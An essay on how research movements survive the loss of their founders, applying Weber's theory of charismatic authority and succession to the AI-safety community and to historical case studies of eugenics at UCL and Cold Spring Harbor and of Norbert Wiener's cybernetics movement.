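# Founder charisma and succession in research movements concerned with AI risk

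## Charisma, succession and intellectual movements: the basic ideas

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. It began around 2000 as a worry shared by a few people on the margins of computer science and philosophy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his essays drew readers to the website LessWrong, around which the rationalist community grew. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, also philosophers at Oxford, started effective altruism around 2009, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The movement later put much of its money and talent into AI risk.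 These circles overlapped, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes them as having merged into one community, which sustains itself by recruiting people and producing knowledge, each of which supports the other.

A movement that gathers around a few people is vulnerable to losing them. Followers find out how much the movement depended on its founders only after those founders die, quit, lose their posts or fall into disgrace. Sociologists have studied this problem for about a century, mostly in churches, parties and states, and more recently in the sciences.

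### Three types of authority

Most of the vocabulary comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, an English translation of part of a work published posthumously in 1922, he defined authority as the probability that a given group of people will obey commands from a given source. Such obedience requires at least some willingness, and normally a belief that the person in charge has a right to command. Weber classified authority by the basis of that belief.

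Under legal authority, people obey impersonal rules, and they obey an official, such as an elected president, only within the powers of the office. Under traditional authority, they obey a person, such as a patriarch or hereditary chief, whose position is sacred by custom. Custom also limits what that person can do. Under charismatic authority, they obey a person because they believe that person has exceptional gifts. Weber took the word charisma, which means "gift of grace", from the language of early Christianity.

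For Weber, charisma depends on how followers regard the leader, not on whether the leader's gifts are real. His examples therefore include shamans as well as Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a very sophisticated swindler, and Kurt Eisner, an intellectual carried away by his own success as a demagogue. Weber also warned that the three types of authority seldom appear in pure form in history.

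Weber did not count mere influence, such as a person may have through skill in discussion, as authority, although he conceded that a salon can come very close to having it. This exclusion matters for research movements because their founders rarely give orders. When a reader changes career because Yudkowsky or MacAskill has argued that a problem is urgent, the relation is near Weber's borderline, and "charismatic authority" describes it only loosely.

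### Why charisma does not last

Charismatic authority is unstable partly because it needs continued proof. A leader who fails for long, and above all one whose leadership does not benefit the followers, is likely to lose their belief and, with it, the authority. Weber's most vivid example is the Chinese emperor. A drought, flood or defeat could force him into public penance or even abdication, because it was seen as a sign that he lacked the virtue his position required.

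A founder's warning of catastrophe can be fully confirmed only if the catastrophe happens and ruins everyone, including the founder's followers. Followers therefore have to judge by smaller signs, such as whether the founder's forecasts about AI hold up and whether able people take the argument seriously.

Charisma's other weakness is that it contains no rule for replacing the leader. The pure type has no appointments, dismissals, careers or salaries, and no fixed division of powers. The leader calls disciples and intervenes when they fall short. If a second person claims the same gift, only a contest can decide between them. Weber concluded that charisma exists in pure form only while a movement is starting. After that it turns into tradition, rules or a mixture of the two, unless the group dissolves.

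Barisione, in *Reviving meta-personal charisma in Max Weber*, objects that later scholars have read Weber's account of charisma too narrowly, as a theory of remarkable personalities. In large parts of Weber's work, he argues, charisma also resides in roles, institutions and rituals of investiture, and a crisis can activate it, as a drought does for a magician or an enemy attack for a warlord. On that reading, a founder can lose authority without doing anything wrong, because the emergency has passed. A founder could also gain authority without any new achievement, if rapid progress in AI makes their old warning look prophetic.

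### Six ways to find a successor

Succession here means the passing of a founder's authority, not just a job title, to another person or body. Weber listed six main ways charismatic groups have managed it.

| Way of finding a successor | Weber's example | What makes the successor legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for someone with the right signs | The search for a new Dalai Lama, a child whose traits point to a reincarnation | The criteria, which harden into tradition |
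| Revelation through oracles, lots or divine judgment | Saul, by tradition the choice of an old war oracle in Israel | The technique of selection |
| Designation by the leader | Roman magistrates, and later the Roman dictators | The act of naming, together with the followers' recognition |
| Designation by the leader's staff | Bishops, whom the clergy named and the lay community recognized | At first, having found the right person; later, correct procedure |
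| Heredity | The Ottoman dynasty, where the successful heir had to eliminate the other candidates | Descent, even if the heir has no gifts at all |
| Charisma attached to an office | Priests, who receive it through the laying on of hands | The rite, whatever the priest's personal qualities |

In every row, the basis of legitimacy has shifted from the leader's own gifts to a list of signs, a procedure, a bloodline or a ceremony. Weber thought succession so decisive because a group that solves the problem has already begun to live under a different kind of authority.

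Weber insisted that designation by the staff was originally a duty to identify the one person who truly had the gift, rather than an election. The minority might be right, and a wrong choice called for atonement. A modern board choosing a director looks similar and can transfer the title quickly, but its vote can't determine whether followers will listen to the new director as they listened to the founder.

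### How routine sets in

Routinization is Weber's term for the whole process by which authority based on a person comes to be based on rules, offices, tradition or property. Succession makes this process visible, but the process starts earlier and continues afterwards, and much of it concerns how people earn a living.

At first a small band of enthusiasts lives on gifts, or on plunder if the leader is a warlord. Few people will live like that for long, because they want families and a secure position. Most of them must eventually earn a living from their calling, or the movement falls apart. Both the followers and the leader's immediate staff want the community to continue, and Weber thought the staff wanted it more because their own standing depends on it.

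Irregular gifts cannot pay for permanent administration, so the group has to arrange a steady income. A paid staff then separates from the ordinary members, as clergy separate from laity, and sets conditions for joining it, such as training or a test. Weber observed that people can awaken charisma in someone and test for it but cannot teach it, so a school has to teach something else. This bears directly on research movements. He added that a successor chosen by the staff cannot oppose entrance requirements as a genuinely charismatic leader can.

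Positions become offices with defined duties, or property that the holders expect to keep. The new arrangements also justify whatever control over money and goods the staff has acquired. Weber counted the wish for security, including economic security, among the decisive motives of the process.

Conflict usually follows, because people remember the founder's personal claims to authority. Weber's example is the power to absolve mortal sins, which martyrs and ascetics first held through their own holiness and bishops and priests later acquired through their office. The two kinds of claim conflicted repeatedly until the Puritan revolution. A modern equivalent would be a founder who holds no post but whose blog still has more influence than the director's strategy document.

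Weber's account is a classification with historical illustrations, and it does not predict which movements will survive the routinization of charisma. Decades later, there was still little evidence on how routinization happens inside organizations. The dissertation *How is charisma routinized?* starts from a 1998 remark by the leadership theorists Conger and Kanungo that "we know almost nothing" about it.

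### An initiator and an organizer

One proposed explanation of the mechanism is that lasting movements need two leaders. In *Toward a Theory of the Routinization of Charisma*, Toth (1972) noticed that successful movements often have a pair at the top, such as Jesus and Peter, Joseph Smith and Brigham Young, Lenin and Stalin, or Gandhi and Nehru. The first leader, who is strange and compelling, issues what Toth calls the "outer call" and gathers the followers. The second is more practical and supplies the "inner consolidation" by building an organization to hold them.

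In the full sequence, the first leader forms an inner circle and is then lost suddenly, ideally at the height of success. The circle leads as a group for a while. One member then rises above the others, issues a call to organize, and makes the lost founder into the symbol that justifies the new order. The loss can be any end to the first leader's role, not only death.

Toth also describes a succession that failed. After Martin Luther King Jr. was murdered in 1968, Ralph Abernathy took over King's civil rights organization, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, and went ahead with the Poor People's March on Washington, which was already being planned. Rain, factions and poor organization spoiled the march. In Toth's view, the movement needed a consolidator, but Abernathy kept imitating King without having his gifts.

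Toth's theory of two leaders is attractive but far too easy to confirm. Toth allows one person to play both parts, as Fidel Castro did in Cuba, and allows the founder's martyrdom to be symbolic, so almost any movement that survived will fit. The list of pairs even includes Spiro Agnew and Richard Nixon, both of whom had resigned in disgrace by August 1974. Toth called the interpretations highly speculative and left open whether two leaders are the rule or the exception, and whether having a second leader is associated with success. The distinction between attracting people and organizing them is still useful, because a movement may lose the person who did one job while keeping the person who does the other.

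### Movements inside science

Prophets and revolutionaries are an imperfect model for researchers. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) adapted research on social movements to the academic world. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as an organized, contested effort to change what a field studies or how it studies it. Its core members share a programme that meets resistance, since a programme nobody opposed would not need a movement. The movement is political because its success would redistribute attention, posts and money, and it lasts for a limited time.

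Frickel and Gross put forward four propositions about when such movements emerge and succeed:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when intellectuals of high status have complaints against the main tendencies of their day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, such as jobs, research funds and prestige.
3. Its chances improve with its access to places where members can have sustained contact with possible recruits, for example laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments.
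4. Its success depends on members presenting their ideas in ways that speak to the existing concerns of people in the field.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, interviewed Frickel for the institute's website in July 2014. In the interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) described the propositions as promising but only a starting point, since they came from case studies rather than a comprehensive analysis. Frickel compared the theory to a recipe for collective action by experts, with the product "still under development". He also rejected the belief that the best new ideas drive science. Good ideas are necessary, he said, but the ones that win have champions who build networks and alliances for them.

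The philosopher of social science Daniel Little doubts that this amounts to a general theory. In *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, Little (2014) prefers to call it a set of generalizations about conditions that help or hinder movements, with little detail on how particular institutions and networks produced a particular change. A more basic limit for the study of founders is that Frickel and Gross asked how movements emerge, gain followers and prestige, and reach some stability, and none of their four propositions concerns what happens after a leader is gone. Frickel told Muehlhauser that he would like to see research on long-term patterns of emergence and decline, but that he had not yet worked out how to identify and code such movements systematically.

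If a movement depends on resources and recruiting grounds, as the propositions suggest, then losing a founder should hurt it most when donors trusted only that founder, or when newcomers entered only through that founder's seminar or website. This is an inference from the theory, and Frickel and Gross did not test it.

In a related account, the scattering of the original group is a sign of health. In the sociologist Nicholas Mullins's 1973 model, as summarized in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, a cluster of researchers at one institution develops its own culture and recruits students. If the students succeed in their own right, the work outgrows a single institution and the cluster disperses into a specialty. Most groups never reach this stage. The drawback of dispersal is that no single person or body can speak for the movement or direct it.

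### What exactly survives

"Did the movement survive?" is therefore too blunt a question. A movement is a set of people pursuing a contested programme. An organization is a body with staff, a budget and usually a legal existence. A field is wider than either. Fligstein and McAdam (2011) treat it as a social arena whose members take account of one another and share an understanding of its purpose, its rules and who holds power in it. An institute can close while its former students fill posts elsewhere. An organization can also outlive the movement that created it, keeping its name and paid staff when few of its people still want what the founder wanted. Institutionalization, which means acquiring lasting posts, funds, journals, training and formal rules, may protect any of the three without protecting the others.

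Five questions make the cases comparable.

1. How did the movement lose its founder? Death can turn a founder into a symbol, as in Toth's sequence. Disgrace attacks the proof on which, in Weber's account, the authority depended. A founder who resigns or is forced out may still be around to compete with the successor.
2. Who held the money? A fund with its own trustees can outlast a person, while a patron's personal trust in a founder may not pass to anyone else.
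3. What could people teach without the founder? A statistical method or a research problem can go into a textbook. A founder's judgment about which problems matter is much harder to pass on.
4. Did rival centres exist? A second institute or an independent group of students gives people somewhere to go, and it may also contest the succession.
5. What survived? The answer may be an organization, a movement, a field, or only a technique that later users apply without knowing who first championed it or why.

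## Eugenics: Galton, Pearson, Fisher and the American Eugenics Record Office

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by influencing who had children. The English scientist Francis Galton (1822–1911), a cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word in 1883. By the 1920s the movement had societies, laboratories and journals in Britain and the United States. It did terrible harm. Governments that took its advice confined people and sterilized them by force, often after labelling them "feeble-minded", a term that reflected social prejudice more than any medical condition. Its founders left behind statistical methods, organizations and a political programme, which had very different fates. The success of the statistical methods does not justify the politics.

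### A chair for a chosen successor

Galton never held an academic post at University College London (UCL). He had no children, and when he died in January 1911 he left an estate worth £104,487. After legacies to relatives, colleagues and a servant, the rest went to the University of London, the federal body to which UCL belonged. Cain's *Eugenics Money at UCL from Francis Galton* transcribes the clause that created the Galton Professorship of Eugenics. The professor was to collect material on eugenics, draw conclusions, teach and publish, and also to run an office that would advise the public authorities on human inheritance and "urge the conclusions as to social conduct" that followed.

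Galton wanted the university to offer the chair first to the mathematician Karl Pearson (1857–1936), though he did "not impose it as an obligation". He also hoped that the university would preserve the capital, but said that this hope had no legal force. The university could leave the chair vacant for up to four years, but had to use the income during that time to keep the work going.

In Weber's terms, the leader designated his successor, and authority then became attached to an office. Galton could name only one successor, and the university would choose after that. But he fixed the subject of the chair permanently, which caused great trouble half a century later for a professor who wanted to drop it.

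### Pearson's laboratory and his journal

Pearson had directed a eugenics laboratory at UCL since 1907. In 1911 he took the new chair and founded the Department of Applied Statistics, the world's first university statistics department. He and the people around him did much to develop correlation, regression and p-values.

Historians disagree about how much of this work came out of eugenics. Magnello, in *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics*, rejects the common picture of Pearson as Galton's disciple. In Magnello's account, Pearson was prompted by W. F. R. Weldon, a zoologist who wanted to find evidence of natural selection in measurements of animals. Weldon met Pearson in 1891, three years before introducing him to Galton. Pearson later ran laboratories for biometry and eugenics with separate rooms, accounts and methods, and he took on the eugenics laboratory reluctantly, as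 a favour to Galton.

UCL's statisticians now take a different view. They call Pearson "strongly motivated in his study of statistics by his support for eugenics" on a sign about him, the text of which appears on their department's news site, Sample Space (2023). Magnello's dates are good evidence of where the mathematics of the 1890s came from, but the separate accounts are weaker evidence of what Pearson cared about later. In 1925, 14 years after Galton's death, Pearson founded the *Annals of Eugenics*, subtitled *A Journal for the Scientific Study of Racial Problems*.

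Pearson's other journal, *Biometrika*, began in 1901 after another publisher rejected a paper. At the time, biometricians and Mendelians were fighting over heredity. The biometricians, who followed Galton, measured traits such as height in large populations and calculated correlations between relatives. The Mendelians, led by William Bateson at Cambridge, traced separate hereditary factors through breeding experiments. Pearson and Galton complained that the biologists of the Royal Society could not understand biometric papers. Pearson could publish in his own journal without their approval, and other biometricians now depended on him to accept their papers. Aldrich (2013), in *Karl Pearson's Biometrika*, counts over 200 contributions by Pearson in 35 years and concludes that the journal "could not be separated from the man".

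R. A. Fisher (1890–1962), a Cambridge mathematician and committed eugenicist, knew the work of both the biometricians and the Mendelians. In a 1918 paper he showed that many Mendelian factors acting together would produce the smooth variation that the biometricians measured, which ought to have ended the quarrel between the two groups. He had first sent the paper to the Royal Society, whose referees were Pearson and the Mendelian Reginald Punnett. According to History of Information's *Ronald A. Fisher Founds Biometrical Genetics*, both felt unable to judge parts of it and expressed reservations. The society did not reject it, but Fisher took it to Edinburgh instead and feuded with Pearson from then on. In 1919 he turned down a post under Pearson and went to Rothamsted, an agricultural research station.

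*The Statistician and "the Stats"* (Aldrich, 2019) recounts the dispute that followed between Pearson and Fisher. In August 1920 Pearson rejected a paper in which Fisher criticized earlier work in *Biometrika*. No society ran the journal, so Fisher had nobody to appeal to, and he never tried to publish there again. In 1922 he corrected Pearson's best-known test, the chi-square test, which measures how far observed counts depart from what a theory predicts. They disagreed about how many of the numbers in a table are free to vary once its totals are fixed, and Fisher was right. Pearson replied in print that Fisher's view was "entirely erroneous" and that he had done statistics no service by spreading it through the Royal Statistical Society's journal. When that journal turned down Fisher's next paper on the test, he suspected that its editors were afraid of Pearson, and he resigned from the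 society. Fisher's suspicion is the only evidence that Pearson's anger led to the rejection.

Pearson delayed his critic Fisher but could not stop him from publishing. An Italian journal took several of the papers, and the Cambridge Philosophical Society published seven more in the 1920s and 1930s. Fisher's 1925 textbook, *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, went through 14 editions. He also had a patron in Leonard Darwin, a son of Charles Darwin and president of the Eugenics Education Society, a campaigning body founded in 1907. During the First World War, the society paid Fisher £100 a year for about a quarter of his time, and he wrote part of his early work in its offices. Pearson treated such groups as competitors and, Cain notes, forbade his staff to attend the international eugenics congresses.

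### The split of 1933

When Pearson retired in 1933, the university divided his responsibilities. Fisher received the Galton chair, the Galton Laboratory and the *Annals of Eugenics*. Pearson's son Egon became head of the Department of Applied Statistics and, after his father's death in 1936, managing editor of *Biometrika*. The division went against Karl Pearson's wishes, according to MacTutor's *Egon Sharpe Pearson*, and Fisher disliked it just as much.

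Fisher therefore had the founder's chair, while Egon Pearson had the founder's name and journal. Pearson was a serious statistician who was developing a theory of hypothesis testing with the Polish mathematician Jerzy Neyman, so he did not owe his position only to his family. But the two departments soon fell out. At a meeting in March 1935, Fisher remarked that Neyman had been "somewhat unwise in his choice of topics". Pearson replied by referring to the "widespread belief in Professor Fisher's infallibility", and relations never recovered.

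Fisher had fewer resources than his predecessor. The University of Adelaide's *University College, London 1933-1943* describes his laboratory as small, short of money and dependent on outside sponsors. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for a unit to study blood groups, and the Eugenics Society gave an annual grant to keep the *Annals* going. Fisher filled the *Annals* with statistics and, in Aldrich's phrase, made it "his own version of Biometrika". His control of the journal came with his post, so he lost it when he left for a chair at Cambridge in 1943, though he kept his reputation. He published only one more article in the *Annals*.

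When Karl Pearson died, the statistician Udny Yule, who had known both Pearson and Fisher, joked that the "Karlovingian" era had given way to the "Piscatorial" one, a play on Karl and on the Latin for fisherman. Fisher was not grateful to his predecessor. In 1948 he published a short history of biometry that concentrated on Galton and did not mention Pearson.

The work survived the hostility. At a 1957 gathering for the centenary of Pearson's birth, the statistician David Heron said that four chairs now covered what Pearson had done alone (Cain, *Karl Pearson Given Centenary Celebration at UCL, 1957*). Mullins's model, in which a successful cluster disperses into a specialty, fits this well, although here the university dispersed the cluster and the people concerned objected.

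### Penrose turns the methods around

Fisher also disapproved of his own successor. Lionel Penrose, a Quaker physician who had studied psychoanalysis in Vienna, took the Galton chair in 1945 with the support of J. B. S. Haldane, UCL's professor of biometry. Penrose thought eugenics unscientific. He had examined 1,280 people with mental disabilities at Colchester for a survey published in 1938 and found many different causes, some hereditary and some not.

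The argument he entered had been going on for decades, and much of it was about arithmetic. In 1917 Punnett had assumed that a single recessive gene caused "feeble-mindedness", so that only people with two copies were affected. If the gene has frequency *q* and people mate at random, the affected share of the population is *q*². If no affected person has children, the gene's frequency in the next generation is *q*/(1 + *q*). If *q* is 0.1, for example, one person in 100 is affected. After one generation *q* falls to about 0.091 and the affected share to about 0.83 in 100, a drop of roughly 17%. As the gene becomes rarer, the decline slows almost to nothing, because nearly all the remaining copies are in healthy carriers. Punnett estimated that going from 3 cases per 1,000 to 1 per 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years.

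Punnett, himself a eugenicist, concluded that the movement had to find the carriers. Critics concluded instead that sterilization was futile. Fisher answered in 1924 by stressing the initial 17% reduction and arguing that affected people tended to marry each other, which would make sterilization work faster. The Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of his article.

Penrose attacked the idea, which both men had largely taken for granted, that mental disability was mainly hereditary. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) shows that he did so using Fisher's own methods. In the 1918 paper, Fisher had worked out how to divide the variation in a trait among different causes. Penrose applied this to mental disability and found that the correlations between relatives did not fit a simple model in which the effects of many genes add up. He also pointed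 out that brothers and sisters share a home as well as genes, so their resemblance exaggerates the effect of heredity. He concluded that a slightly better environment could "easily swamp" in one generation any effect of differences in birth rates.

Anyone with the training could use Fisher's method, including an opponent who wanted to destroy the cause Fisher valued it for. The spread of a founder's methods is therefore poor evidence that the founder's aims have spread with them.

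### The Eugenics Record Office

The leading American centre produced no comparable method. In 1910 the biologist Charles Davenport persuaded the widow of the railway magnate E. H. Harriman to pay for a Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. Davenport directed it and put Harry Laughlin, a former school superintendent, in charge of daily work. The office trained fieldworkers in summer courses and, according to the Eugenics Archive's *Eugenics Record Office (ERO)*, collected hundreds of thousands of family pedigrees. It also lobbied for state sterilization laws and for limits on immigration.

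Mrs Harriman handed over the office, with an endowment of $500,000, to the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation. From January 1918 the office was one unit of a larger organization with other priorities. The DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, an in-house document from about the time of the closure, blame successive reorganizations for a loss of "unity, purpose and administrative efficiency".

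Davenport retired in 1934. The following year Carnegie brought in outside scientists, who judged the office's research "unsatisfactory" and "futile" (National Park Service, 2023). The staff had treated traits such as "self-respect" and "holding a grudge" as measurable and inherited. The reviewers advised the office to stop mixing research with propaganda. Laughlin rejected their findings and stayed in his post until 1939, when Carnegie's new president, Vannevar Bush, forced him to retire. The office closed on 31 December 1939, and Carnegie ended its remaining eugenics research by 1944.

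The office's dependence on a single parent body, Carnegie, mattered more to its closure than its founder's departure, although the review came soon after Davenport left. He might not have saved it had he stayed, because geneticists had been attacking its data since the late 1920s and Laughlin's sympathy for Nazi race policy was a growing embarrassment. According to the in-house notes, Carnegie had undertaken "a definite trust", as a university does, by accepting the Harriman endowment. Whatever its legal merits, this argument did not keep the office open. Independent experts could also tell Carnegie that it would lose little by closing the office. In the *L.C. Dunn letter to President Merriam*, the geneticist L. C. Dunn advised Carnegie's president that researchers in university laboratories could probably obtain much the same results in human heredity.

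### Where the programme became law

In Britain the organizations lasted, but their political programme mostly failed. The Eugenics Education Society had over 1,000 members by 1914. It could claim some credit for the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which allowed the authorities to confine people indefinitely as "feeble-minded". The Act did grave harm, but the society did not get the sterilization law it wanted.

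Bateson, the founder of the Mendelians, was one obstacle for the eugenicists. He sympathized with eugenics but refused to join their society because he feared that an applied cause would take over his young science. He died in February 1926. A year later the eugenicists wrote to the members of the Genetical Society to ask for their support. They soon gained four recruits, including Edith Rebecca Saunders, who had founded the Genetical Society with Bateson. Even so, Parliament rejected the eugenicists' sterilization bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

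To protect genetics from the eugenicists, Bateson had also encouraged geneticists to avoid public comment, and this custom outlived him. In 1934 a member of the Genetical Society proposed that its committee be free to comment publicly on questions of heredity, because he wanted to answer Nazi claims about "Jewish blood". Haldane, then the society's president, opposed Nazism but had warned that a split would do more harm than a protest would do good. The members rejected the proposal by ten votes to five, and the custom kept geneticists quiet about Nazi race doctrine.

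In the United States, by contrast, the Eugenics Record Office closed but the laws it had promoted remained. More than 30 states adopted sterilization laws based on Laughlin's model, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization. American authorities sterilized more than 60,000 people over the century. Laughlin's model also influenced the German law of 1933, under which the Nazi state sterilized about 400,000 people before it went on to mass murder. Aylward and colleagues stress that sterilization programmes in the United States and Canada continued after 1945. Officials with a budget can enforce a statute without a living founder, a respected research institute or even sound evidence.

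### New names for old bodies

Penrose disliked the word "eugenics" so much that he avoided his department's headed notepaper. In 1954 he renamed the *Annals of Eugenics* the *Annals of Human Genetics*, explaining that its recent papers had been almost entirely about human genetics. The department was harder to change because Galton's bequest paid for a chair of eugenics, and the legal and financial complications horrified administrators. Penrose began the process after Haldane retired in 1957 and finished it in 1963, when he became head of the Department of Human Genetics and Biometry.

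The societies took longer to drop the word "eugenics." The American Eugenics Society's journal, *Eugenics Quarterly*, became *Social Biology* in 1969, and the society became the Society for the Study of Social Biology a few years later. Britain's Eugenics Society became the Galton Institute in 1989, which kept the link to the field's founder, and then the Adelphi Genetics Forum in 2021.

An older school of historians held that better genetics had ended eugenics, which would mean that the renaming of eugenics institutions marked a real change. Many scholars now see continuity, because eugenic societies carried on after the war and eugenic ideas continued to inform mainstream research. There is evidence for both views, and the institutions differed. The Eugenics Record Office changed only its name when it became the Genetics Record Office in July 1939. Laughlin stayed in charge, and the office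 closed six months later. At UCL, research had moved from pedigrees to medical and laboratory studies before Penrose renamed the department, and Aylward and colleagues think his reforms deprived eugenics of its "securest foothold" in British universities.

When Fisher took over the *Annals*, he replaced the subtitle about "racial problems" with one about "the genetic study of human populations". *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) offers this as evidence that he did not support racial discrimination. It may be, but it isn't evidence that he had given up eugenics. He was serving on the Eugenics Society's council at the time, and the society was helping to pay for the journal.

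Even some of Penrose's allies did not see a complete break with eugenics. Haldane welcomed his appointment in 1945 by predicting that the eugenic movement would now become "a good deal more concrete". There is a similar disagreement about prenatal testing. Bodmer and colleagues consider it fundamentally different from the old programme because parents now choose for their own sake and their children's rather than for the supposed good of society. That distinction depends on whether parents choose freely, whatever a clinic or department calls itself.

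### Disgrace after death

Scandal over its founders reached eugenics very late. At the end of 2018, UCL opened an inquiry into its part in the movement, led by the law professor Iyiola Solanke. The inquiry's report, published on 28 February 2020, recommended that UCL apologize and rename spaces and awards that honoured eugenicists (Times Higher Education, *UCL to begin process of renaming buildings named after eugenicists*, 2020). In June UCL announced that it would take down the signs on the Galton Lecture Theatre, the Pearson Building and the Pearson Lecture Theatre, and in January 2021 it formally apologized (Sample Space, 2021). Carnegie's president had formally apologized in August 2020 (Isaacs, *Statement on Eugenics Research*, 2020). That same summer the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization, publicly reassessed its founder, John Muir.

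By then Galton had been dead for 109 years and Pearson for 84. Nobody's job depended on their reputations, and statisticians could go on using correlation. The dispute was over honours and how far the university should investigate its own past and present. The blog DC Science reports that nine of the inquiry's 16 members refused to sign the report and issued their own recommendations, and it criticises the report for going no further than the 1930s. The inquiry also had no mandate to investigate the London Conference on Intelligence, a meeting on race and intelligence that an honorary lecturer had convened at UCL. Students' Union UCL notes that the meeting had taken place there four times and that its discovery had prompted much of the concern.

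Fisher's reputation caused the sharper dispute among scientists. Rothamsted, his Cambridge college and the Society for the Study of Evolution removed his name from buildings or awards. Bodmer, a former student of Fisher's, and colleagues replied that his eugenic ideas did not outweigh his contributions to science, and that he had supported only voluntary sterilization. Aylward and colleagues answered that eugenics was central to Fisher's science, and that historians had shown this in decades of work that his defenders barely cited. They also pointed to a reference he wrote in 1948 for Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist who had worked with the Nazi regime. In it Fisher said the Nazis had sincerely wished to benefit the German people, "especially by the elimination of manifest defectives", and that he would have supported such a movement himself.

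Bodmer and colleagues deny that "elimination" meant killing or compulsion, and cite Fisher's support for a government committee that in the early 1930s backed voluntary sterilization and rejected compulsion. But they also report that the committee's safeguards let a parent or guardian consent when a doctor doubted that the patient could. The sterilization of the people eugenicists most wanted to sterilize could therefore count as "voluntary" when only someone else had consented.

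## Cybernetics: Norbert Wiener and a movement absorbed by other fields

Cybernetics was the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) made it famous with a book of that name in 1948, taking the word from the Greek for "steersman". Unlike Galton, who left eugenics an endowed chair, Wiener left cybernetics no chair, institute or fund. He had been estranged from his closest collaborators for about twelve years when he died. Few researchers now call themselves cyberneticians, although engineers, neuroscientists, computer scientists and family therapists use ideas that cyberneticians developed.

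### Feedback and the logical neuron

During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A gun that follows an aeroplane has to measure how far off target it is and use that error to correct its aim, which engineers call feedback. If the mechanism corrects a fraction *k* of the error at each step, the remaining error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. If *k* is 0.5, the error halves each time. If *k* is 1.5, the gun overshoots and swings back and forth across the target in ever smaller movements. If *k* is above 2, the swings grow until the gun cannot be aimed.

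The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth knew of a similar failure in people. In some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, the hand swings more and more widely as they reach for an object. In a 1943 paper, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that purpose, in an animal or a machine, is behaviour that feedback steers towards a goal.

The other founding paper of 1943 came from Chicago, where the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts treated the nerve cell as a switch. Their idealized neuron fires when the number of active inputs reaches a threshold. With two inputs, it computes "and" if the threshold is two and "or" if the threshold is one. Networks of such units can carry out any logical operation. Lettvin, a doctor who lived and worked with both men, recalls in *Warren and Walter* that McCulloch knew no real brain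 worked this way. The important point for McCulloch was that parts very like neurons could do such things at all.

Wiener extended these ideas from gun mounts to politics. *The Inner Turbulence of Genius* (Davis, 2005) recounts his prediction that rigid political systems without corrective feedback, such as the Soviet Union, would face collapse. Extending the ideas this far attracted both followers and critics.

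### Two leaders

The movement took shape at a series of meetings in New York, funded by the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, which supported medical research. The first was on 8 and 9 March 1946. The American Society for Cybernetics lists a core group of 21, including Wiener, Pitts, the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. McCulloch chaired. The meetings continued until 1953 and took the name "Cybernetics" only after Wiener's book came out (Umpleby, 2008, *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*). The physicist Heinz von Foerster, a newcomer from Vienna, had suggested the change.

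The participants often disagreed about what they were doing. When the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby presented a machine that restored its own balance, Bigelow answered that it might be a beautiful replica of something, "but heaven only knows what". In an essay on the meetings, the American Society for Cybernetics warns against idealizing them and doubts that they ever produced a coherent field. The meetings were also hard to get into. Lettvin and a friend once tried to gatecrash with an invented talk about sex hormones, and the members politely threw them out. Lettvin still credited the meetings with creating opportunities for bright students who were willing to risk working on a science that did not yet exist.

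Wiener was the public figure. According to The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener*, he was famous as a child prodigy and again late in life, after thirty years of comparative obscurity. McCulloch credited him with the name "cybernetics" in *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*. But people who knew both men did not necessarily regard Wiener as the founder. In Web of Stories' *Warren McCulloch*, Marvin Minsky, one of the first AI researchers, said McCulloch was a great pioneer of cybernetics even before Wiener's book. McCulloch also did much of the recruiting. He brought von Foerster into the Macy group, and in 1949 he gave the opening talk at the first meeting of the Ratio Club, a circle of young British scientists with similar interests.

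This looks like Toth's pairing of a leader who attracts followers with another who organizes them. In Toth's sequence, however, the organizer takes over after the first leader is gone and turns that person into a symbol. Wiener broke with McCulloch, the organizer, and remained alive, famous and within walking distance of McCulloch's laboratory.

### The break of 1952

Wiener had been close to Pitts since 1943. Pitts was a runaway from Detroit with no high-school diploma, and Wiener took him on at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) after they spent an hour together at a blackboard. In late 1950 Wiener persuaded MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics to bring in brain researchers. McCulloch, who wanted to learn mathematical methods from Wiener, gave up a full professorship of psychiatry at the University of Illinois to come as a research associate, without a faculty post.

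McCulloch arrived in 1951 with Lettvin and another physiologist, Patrick Wall. In 1952 Wiener, who was staying in Mexico City, sent a registered letter to Jerome Wiesner, the group's protector at the laboratory, ending all relations with McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin. Lettvin (1998) gives the 1952 date in his autobiographical essay, *Jerome Lettvin*, but *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, Brown's (2006) review of Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman's biography of Wiener, puts the split in 1951.

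Conway and Siegelman trace the letter to Wiener's wife, Margaret. By their account, she hated McCulloch's drinking, his liberal politics and his freewheeling life, and feared his company would worsen her husband's depression. She told Wiener that several young men in McCulloch's group had taken advantage of one of the Wieners' daughters years earlier. The biographers had new material from both daughters and interviewed Lettvin, who suggested the accusation was a lie.

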